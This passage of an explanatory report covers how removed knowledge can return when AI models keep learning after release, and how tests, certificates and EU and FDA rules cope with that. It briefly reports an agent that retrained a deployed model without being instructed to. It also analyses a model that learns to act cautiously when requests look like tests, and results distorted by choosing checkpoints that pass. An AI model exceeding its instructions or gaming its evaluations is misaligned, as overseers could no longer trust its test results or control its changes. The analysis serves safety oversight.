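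In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) calculate a region of weight values in which a chosen property holds at every point. They give each weight a lower and an upper limit, then work out the worst output that any combination of weights within those limits could produce.

Suppose a model multiplies one weight by 2 and another by 3, adds the results, and is right whenever the total is above 3. With weights of 0.5 and 1.0, the total is 4. If each weight can change by up to 0.1, the lowest possible total is 0.4 × 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.5, so the model is right for any weights within that limit. If each can change by up to 0.3, the total could fall to 2.5, so the model is no longer guaranteed to be right.

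The method searches for the largest region of weight values that passes this test. If later training pushes a weight past its limit, the software moves it back. The guarantee holds whatever the new training data contains, even if a malicious user wrote it. When the model has several earlier tasks to preserve, its weights have to stay where the regions for those tasks overlap.

The certificate applies to one property and one kind of data. Because the developer checks the property on a sample, the result also needs a margin for error:

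margin = √(ln(1/β) / 2N)

With N = 1,000 test questions and a 1% chance (β) of being wrong, the margin is 4.8 percentage points. To certify an error rate below 10%, the worst-case rate on the sample would have to be 5.2% or lower.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified small image classifiers and single layers placed on top of larger language models. In one experiment, they trained one such layer to recognise hate speech in one collection of comments and then updated it on five others. The updates usually lost little accuracy on the new collection, and the certificates guaranteed a useful level of accuracy on the first. But for deep networks, the estimated worst case becomes increasingly pessimistic, which may leave the early layers so little room to change that they are effectively frozen.

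In principle, the same method could certify that a model lacks removed knowledge. A developer might show that, with any weights in the region, the model correctly answers no more than 30% of 1,000 questions on the removed subject. This would give a stronger guarantee than testing a single version, because it would cover every version of the model within the region. It would not cover other kinds of questions, or facts that the model reads in a document.

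How much the model could learn under such a certificate depends on how the developer removed the knowledge. If unlearning only hid it, weights that reveal it may be very close to the current ones, as the experiments with a few dozen updates suggest. The certified region would then have to be tiny. It might be larger for a model that never learned the subject. Nobody has yet calculated such a region for a whole language model.

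### Fixed and adaptable parts

A simpler way to limit change is to freeze most of the model and let only one part learn, as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues did with their hate-speech classifiers. A layer on top can sort comments using features the frozen model already computes, but it could not teach an assistant a new programming language if the model lacked the features needed for that.

Their tests on handwritten digits show how hard it is to decide what to freeze. In the hardest version, a network that had learned two digits had to learn two more without leaving its certified region, and it reached only 20% accuracy on the new digits. When the researchers used only the first task to choose which weights to freeze, accuracy reached at most 39%. When they also used some data from the next task, they froze 82.5% of the weights and accuracy rose to 73%. However, the developer of a general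 assistant seldom knows what its users will need it to learn next.

Freezing weights does not always preserve the behavior they produce. Some of Cheng's edited facts became inaccessible even though the layers that held them stayed frozen, and the same could happen to an implanted belief. Conversely, unlearned knowledge could remain in the frozen part and become accessible again once the adaptable part learned to retrieve it. If the developer had instead filtered the subject out of the training data, the frozen part would contain little to retrieve, but the adaptable part could still learn the subject from new text.

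The main advantage, as with LoRA, is that the operator can remove the adaptable part. If each customer has a separate one, a subject that one customer teaches the model does not spread to the others. This also stops useful lessons from spreading, and much of the commercial appeal of continual learning comes from pooling them.

### Leaving flagged conversations out

A developer could also let the assistant answer as usual but exclude certain conversations from its training. Wrongly excluding a conversation does less harm than wrongly refusing a request, because the user still gets an answer. The developer can therefore flag more conversations.

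A classifier may still exclude more unrelated conversations than relevant ones. Suppose an assistant has a million conversations a day, 1,000 of them about a removed subject. A classifier that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would exclude 950 relevant conversations and 9,990 others. The mistakes would probably cluster in neighbouring subjects, so an assistant kept ignorant of dangerous virology might also learn little from hospital laboratories. It would also miss complaints about unnecessary refusals in those subjects, so it would be slow to correct those refusals.

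The model would still train on 50 relevant conversations a day. Flagging cuts its exposure by 95%, which could help a lot against slow relearning of filtered knowledge. It helps much less against benign relearning, which can happen without any text on the subject.

### Longer sequences and larger models

None of these methods has a long record on a large model.

| Study | Largest model updated | Longest series of new tasks | What the researchers tested |
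|---|---|---|---|
| Alssum and colleagues | 7 billion weights | One | Unsafe answers |
| Guo and colleagues | 7 billion weights | Five | Refusals, truthfulness and bias |
| Bach and colleagues | 8 billion weights | Four | Unsafe answers, truthfulness and general ability |
| Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues | Small image networks, or one layer on a frozen model | Four, after the first | Accuracy on earlier tasks |

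Guo and colleagues cite evidence that larger models drift back towards their pretrained behaviour more strongly. They also warn that training a model on many subjects in succession could use up the directions in which SafeAnchor allows it to learn, although they saw no sign of this after five subjects.

If SafeAnchor kept losing two points per subject, its safety score would fall to 43.6 after about 24 subjects. Ordinary training reached that score after three. A company that released an update every five hours, as Cursor has sometimes done, would make about 1,750 updates a year. Each might change the model far less than training on 5,000 medical questions does, so the number of updates is not directly comparable to the number of subjects. But a method that has lasted through five updates has not yet been shown to last through a year of them.

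## What a test at release can show about a system that later changes

A developer tests one version of a system at release, finds that it cannot answer questions about the removed subject, and infers that the system people use cannot answer them either. This inference is sound as long as the two are the same or differ only in ways that do not affect those answers, but it weakens once the system in use begins to change.

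*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a modern agent as a model coupled with a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. A developer who tests the model without its search tool, or with an empty memory, has therefore tested something different from the product, even if the weights never change.

A system can also get worse because something around it changes. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper, describes a hypothetical hospital that uses several AI systems together. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. A routine update to the first system shifts its estimates, so the second may miss more emergencies even though it has not been changed.

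Most updates will not invalidate a test done at release. An assistant that has learned a customer's invoice format, for example, has probably not learned virology. The test is still evidence about the system after such an update, and the practical question is how quickly that evidence weakens.

### Testing what a model knows and how cheaply it would relearn

In a knowledge test, the developer asks the model questions about the removed subject and counts the right answers. In a relearning test, the developer trains a copy of the model and repeats the questions at intervals. Suppose two home-repair assistants both score 28% on multiple-choice questions about lock-picking, where guessing would score 25%. The developer trains a copy of each on ordinary repair conversations. After 1,000 updates, the first copy scores 29% and the second scores 60%. Both assistants got the same score on the knowledge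 test, but the relearning test shows that the second is unfit to keep learning after release.

What a relearning test can support depends on the material used to train the copy.

| Test | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only, with no training | This version does not give the answers when someone asks in this way | Whether the weights still hold the knowledge |
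| Training on a sample of ordinary use | The knowledge will not return soon if future use resembles the sample | Rare or new kinds of data |
| Training on some removed facts, then asking about others | Unlearning left little hidden knowledge | What the model could learn from new text |
| Training on the removed material itself | Teaching the subject again takes more than the effort tried | Better data or training methods |

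A relearning test gives stronger evidence that removal failed than that it worked. If the knowledge returns within a few dozen harmless updates, the removal is not good enough for a system that keeps learning. If it does not return, the developer knows only that the data, learning rate and training length used in the test did not bring it back. Comparing the model with one that never had the knowledge helps, because faster learning in the tested model can reveal a trace that its answers do not show.

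A knowledge test may be enough for a frozen model that runs only on the developer's servers, since users have no way to train it. If the model learns from its users, they can train it, so the test may no longer be enough.

European guidance already allows for relearning tests. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of the most capable general models, calls for safeguards that withstand fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how the developer releases the model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code also lists fine-tuning as a way to draw out a model's abilities during testing. But predicting what a model will learn in ordinary use, unlike finding the most it can do, requires training data that resembles that use.

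### How long a result stays valid

A relearning test on representative data lets a developer estimate how long a knowledge test will stay valid. Suppose a model scores 28% on 1,000 four-option questions about a removed subject at release, and the developer has set a limit of 35%. If the model guesses whenever it does not know, a score of 28% means that it knows 4% of the answers, and 35% means that it knows about 13%. The developer trains a copy on a sample of ordinary use and finds that the score rises by 1 point for every 1,000 updates. If the live system makes 500 updates a day, then

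days until the limit = (35 − 28) / (0.001 × 500) = 14

The model would reach the limit after 7,000 updates, or 14 days. But 1,000 questions measure the score only approximately. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.28 × 0.72 / 1,000) ≈ 0.028

or about 3 percentage points. The true score at release could therefore be 31%, which leaves 4 points instead of 7. The developer should retest after 4,000 updates, or 8 days. With 4,000 questions the margin would halve, and the retest could wait about 11 days.

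This period is better stated in updates than in days. If the product becomes popular and the system starts making 2,000 updates a day, the 4,000 updates will take two days. The developer should also retest early after any change that makes the trial less representative, such as a higher learning rate or a new group of customers.

The rate at which removed knowledge returns is also uncertain. A short trial cannot measure it, because a rise of 1 point after 1,000 updates is much smaller than the error in comparing two scores, which is about 4 points. Even if the developer runs the trial for 7,000 updates and sees a rise of 7 points, the true rise could be from about 3 to 11 points. At 11 points per 7,000 updates, a true score of 28% would reach the limit in under nine days. Asking the same questions before and after the trial would narrow the range, since much of the variation between questions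 would cancel out.

A retest may not show that the model can safely keep learning. If the prediction holds, the model will score 32% on the eighth day, 3 points below the limit. The margin of error is also 3 points, so the developer could not safely let it do so. They would have to test it with more questions to get a more precise score, repeat the unlearning, or return to an earlier checkpoint. A score of 29% would leave 3 points after allowing for the margin of error, enough for another 3,000 updates at the original rate.

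Testing more often also produces more errors. A developer who tests every eight days runs about 46 tests a year. Each test has about a 2.5% chance of underestimating the true score by more than the margin, so an error this large should occur roughly once a year. It matters only if the model is close to the limit at the time.

### When knowledge returns unevenly

The estimate assumes that knowledge returns at a steady rate, but it can also return suddenly, as the removed names did in Yoon's experiments.

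Suppose a model recovers nothing in ordinary use, but one kind of document raises its score by 10 points at once, and such a document appears on average once in 20,000 updates. A trial of 5,000 updates has a 78% chance of containing none. The developer would then see no rise and might conclude that the removal was permanent. But the live system would have an 18% chance of processing such a document in its first 4,000 updates, before the first retest in the example above. Many short trials on different samples would be more likely to catch this than one trial on a single sample, but no feasible number of trials would rule out a rare trigger.

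A model can also regain knowledge of some parts of the subject and not others. Suppose the 1,000 questions cover 20 laboratory procedures, with 50 questions on each, and the model fully relearns one procedure. It now answers all 50 of those questions correctly instead of 14, which raises its total score only from 28% to 31.6%. That is still under the limit, even though the model could explain one whole procedure. The developer could set a separate limit for each procedure, but a score based on 50 questions has a margin of error of about 12 points, so separate limits would catch the complete return of one procedure but could miss a slow return of several.

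An average over all users hides similar differences. If each customer has its own copy of the model, a copy that learns in a hospital laboratory will drift at a different rate from one that learns in a law firm. A trial on pooled data would underestimate the risk in the laboratory.

The calculation also does not account for updates that nobody planned. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* describes tests in which an agent retrained a deployed model without being instructed to. The security laboratory Irregular reported the tests in September 2026.

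### What the EU AI Act says about systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Before selling one, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

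Under the article on reassessment, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, a change that results from continued learning is not a substantial modification, and so is exempt from reassessment, if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, which explains the rule, adds that the provider must have assessed the change at the time of the conformity assessment.

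The Act therefore allows for products that change, but the exemption depends on how well the provider can predict what the system will learn. CERRE reads the exemption as covering only changes within the limits set in the risk assessment. In the example above, a provider might document that the model's score on the removed subject will stay below 35% and that the provider will retest the model every 4,000 updates. If the knowledge then came back unexpectedly, the exemption would not cover the change, and the provider would have to work out whether the change affected the system's compliance.

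Providers also decide how much change to include in the first assessment. A broad description can spare them later assessments, but they must then show that the system is acceptable across the whole range of changes described. CERRE, whose paper drew on input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, recommends that regulators publish examples of changes that do and do not require a new assessment. The Future of Life Institute's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* reports a complaint from a group of businesses that adopted the Act's rules early that the definition of such changes is vague.

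A provider that discovers removed knowledge has returned may want to repeat the unlearning. CERRE lists unlearning among the technical changes that may alter a system's risk profile, so repeating it might require a new assessment if the provider had not planned for it. Providers would therefore benefit from including repeated unlearning in the original plan.

These duties do not apply yet because a law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. High-risk uses such as recruitment must comply from 2 December 2027, and AI in products already covered by EU safety law from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported the new dates in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

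The exemption also has limited relevance to removed knowledge, because high-risk status depends mostly on what people use a system for. Relearning virology would not make a general chatbot high-risk, and the rules for general-purpose models are more relevant in that case.

### What the EU code says about updates

The code of practice applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable ones. Developers who sign it agree to do a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. Afterwards they run lighter tests, which can be automatic, at "trigger points" they choose. A trigger might be a date, an amount of training or a change in who can use the model.

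The developer also sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. A developer could use these conditions to state how long its tests remain valid, for example by writing that the case for release lapses after 4,000 updates unless a new test supports it. The code also requires a safety margin that accounts for improvements in the model's abilities after the assessment. In the example, the gap between the score at release and the score that would be dangerous has to be large enough to cover what the model will learn before it is tested again.

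The code, as the European Commission sets it out, calls for a new report and a full reassessment when there are reasonable grounds to think something has materially undermined the original explanation. One such ground is a material change in the model's capabilities, for instance through further training or access to new tools. A developer that changes the model deliberately must finish the reassessment before releasing the change. For other changes, it should update the report within a reasonable time after learning of the problem.

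That distinction is hard to apply to continual learning. The developer deliberately switches on the learning, but nobody chooses what each update will teach the model. If every update that materially changed the model counted as deliberate, a company that released one every five hours might have to complete a full assessment each time. If only the decision to switch on learning counted, the model could regain removed knowledge before the developer reported it. A sensible reading would have the developer assess the learning process, including its data, limits and tests, as a deliberate change before it starts, and reassess when the model leaves those limits, though the code does not state this explicitly.

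Developers must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not changed, which would rarely be true of a continually learning model, or if they will release a more capable model within a month. They can also skip it if the model meets the code's test for being as safe as a model already assessed. A model that is updated 500 times a day would go through about 91,000 updates in six months, compared with 4,000 in the example. The six-month rule is therefore mainly a backstop, and the trigger points would have to provide most of the protection.

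### Approving a plan for future changes

American regulators of medical devices have a more developed procedure. The FDA's guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers devices that contain AI. A manufacturer can submit a plan with its application to sell such a device. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects. If the FDA authorises the device with the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

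Suppose a company sells software that looks for lung tumours in scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from new scanners, as long as each new version finds at least as many tumours as the last on a fixed set of images that the company never uses for training. The regulator approves both the method of changing the software and the test for each new version.

For removed knowledge, such a plan might allow a model to learn from customers' documents but require the developer to test it on the removed subject after a fixed number of updates and restore an earlier checkpoint if the score exceeded the limit. This suits continual learning better than approving a single version. But the manufacturer in the example knows what it wants the software to learn. A developer whose assistant learns from millions of conversations can describe in advance how it will learn but not what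 it will learn, so the plan would depend much more on the tests and on what happens after a failure.

### What companies commit to

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective July 2026) is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Its main account of a model's safety is the Risk Report, which describes, as of publication, the model's capabilities, the threats it might pose and the measures against them. If the model kept learning, the report would need an expiry date or a clear statement of how much change it covers.

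For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic relies heavily on safeguards separate from the model's knowledge. It plans to keep at least its current protections, which include misuse classifiers, access controls, and continued testing for ways around its safeguards. A developer can freeze a classifier while the assistant behind it learns, so a test of the classifier may stay valid longer than a test of what the assistant knows. Users would still find new ways to evade the classifier, and it might not recognise dangerous content in a form the assistant had recently learned to produce.

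OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives more frequent releases as a reason to develop evaluations that scale. According to The Decoder, companies increasingly update models without fully retraining them, and OpenAI wants automated tests that can keep up. The company can also reopen a safety assessment when new information emerges, but someone has to collect that information, so tests between releases matter.

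OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, also serves as the public summary of the company's safety measures under the European code. Outsiders can therefore hold OpenAI to the code's provisions on changed models as well as to its own policy.

A columnist in Mint proposes relying on liability as well. Developers would have to build safeguards that survive continual learning, but after that the organisations that deploy the models would be strictly liable for harm, whatever precautions they took. The columnist compares this to electricity, where the supplier's responsibility ends at the meter, and also warns that small models could learn a great deal after release while staying below the size and computing thresholds that trigger scrutiny.

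Strict liability would give a hospital or law firm a strong reason to be careful about how its model learns. But the organisation may not know which subjects the developer removed, and a responsible developer would hesitate to share the dangerous test questions. The organisation could therefore be liable for a change it could not detect. The comparison with electricity works better if the developer also supplies the equivalent of a meter, a test that the organisation can run without seeing the questions.

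### The Oxford proposals

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests four ways to deal with test results going out of date, and acknowledges that none is fully developed. They are most useful together, because each depends on something another provides.

The proposal for drift bounds would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, with a new evaluation if it moved too far. Choosing that distance is difficult. If unlearning only hid the knowledge, a small change in the weights could uncover it, while a much larger change might only teach the model a new file format. Measuring the change in the model's answers is little better if the developer uses ordinary requests. If one request in a million concerns the removed subject, the model's answers to those requests could change completely while 99.9999% of its answers stayed the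 same. A useful limit therefore has to apply to answers on the removed subject, like the 35% in the example. A limit on the weights would be more informative if the developer had certified all the weight settings within it.

Update logs, which record what the model learned from, help find the cause after a test fails. Suppose a model passes a test, learns for 14 days and then fails. If the developer saved a checkpoint each day, it could test the middle one, then the middle of whichever half contained the change, and identify the day in about four tests. It could then restore the checkpoint from the day before and train again without the data that caused the failure.

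Comparing daily checkpoints and checking the log of training data works well when removed knowledge returns suddenly. If the test score rose by half a point a day, the difference between neighbouring checkpoints would be too small to measure, and no single day's data would explain the rise. The log might not help much with benign relearning either, because all the entries would look harmless. Logs also preserve users' conversations, which is a problem when a user asks a company to delete them.

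Compartmentalisation would separate the stable parts of a model, which carry its safety behaviour, from the parts that learn. The learning part may retrieve something hidden in the stable part, so the tests have to cover the two together. If 1,000 customers each have their own learning part, there are 1,000 combinations to test.

Under continuous certification, regulators would monitor a model's behaviour in real time instead of approving it once. The code's trigger points are a modest step towards this, although the developer runs those tests. Regulators would need the power to order a return to an earlier checkpoint, because monitoring alone would only record the problem. They would also need technical staff and secure access to questions on dangerous subjects, and they would have to decide in advance what counts as a failure to avoid negotiating over every small rise in a score.

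The Initiative hopes that interpretability, the study of how models work internally, could make monitoring cheaper. It compares current evaluations to a driving test for a car that modifies itself afterwards. An examiner who watches the car for an hour learns little about how it will drive next month, but might learn more by checking that the brakes are still connected. If researchers had identified the 50 internal features that make a model refuse harmful requests, software could check those features after every batch of updates and might detect damage before the model's behaviour changed.

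Monitoring a model's features with software is more promising for refusals than for removed knowledge. Refusing depends on something present in the model, whereas a model that never learned a subject has no feature for it that the software could monitor. If a model has unlearned a fact, a developer could check for signs that the fact is becoming easier to retrieve, as Song's audit does with names. But the Initiative notes that current methods describe a fixed model rather than how its features change as it learns.

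### Cost, and models that learn from their tests

One objection to frequent retesting is that serious evaluations are slow and expensive. Experts may spend weeks probing a model, and a study of whether it helps people do laboratory work takes even longer. No developer could repeat these evaluations every eight days, let alone for each customer's copy.

The objection is much weaker for a knowledge test, because asking a model 1,000 multiple-choice questions takes negligible computing compared with answering millions of requests a day. For relearning tests, the objection's strength is in between. In the example, the developer trains a copy for 7,000 updates to estimate the rate of return, which justifies only 4,000 updates of the live model. Repeating the trial before every retest would take 1.75 trial updates for each live one, nearly tripling the total training.

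A developer could instead run one long relearning test before release and use it to predict how the model's score on multiple-choice knowledge tests would rise. After release, it would use those knowledge tests to check the prediction. It would repeat the relearning test if the score rose faster than expected or if it changed the data or training method. It would ask experts to evaluate the model only if the multiple-choice tests suggested that a dangerous ability had returned. This plan could miss abilities that the questions don't cover, such as combining facts into a procedure.

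The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative raises the other objection, that a model might learn to pass the tests. The effect would depend on the data the model learned from. If the data included the test questions with their correct answers, the model would relearn part of the removed subject. If the model saw only the questions and was rewarded for cautious replies, it might learn to be cautious whenever a request looked like a test.

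A developer can largely prevent a system from learning from its tests by testing a saved copy with learning turned off and then deleting the copy. Outside evaluators may have to test through the same service as ordinary users, in which case they need the company to promise to keep their conversations out of training. Signatories of the European Commission's code promise not to train on the inputs or outputs of independent evaluators' tests without permission. The code also mentions canary strings, which are unusual sequences of characters that evaluators put in test documents so that developers can find those documents and exclude them from training. A canary string gives no protection if someone copies the questions without it.

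Even if the model has not seen the test questions before, the developer can make the results misleading by choosing versions according to their scores. Suppose a model's true score has risen to 36%, just above a limit of 35%. Because of sampling error, it has about a 25% chance of scoring below the limit on a fresh set of 1,000 questions. If the developer tests checkpoints with the same true score, each on a fresh set, until one passes, the chance of a pass within the first four is about 68%. The developer might do this in good faith, by discarding updates that fail and releasing the next one that passes.

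One remedy is to choose a checkpoint with one set of questions and use a separate, secret set to decide whether to release it. The developer also has to count failures on the secret set instead of drawing new questions until the result improves. A system that updates every few hours would need either a large supply of secret questions or a rule that stops the learning after a certain number of failures until someone has found the cause.
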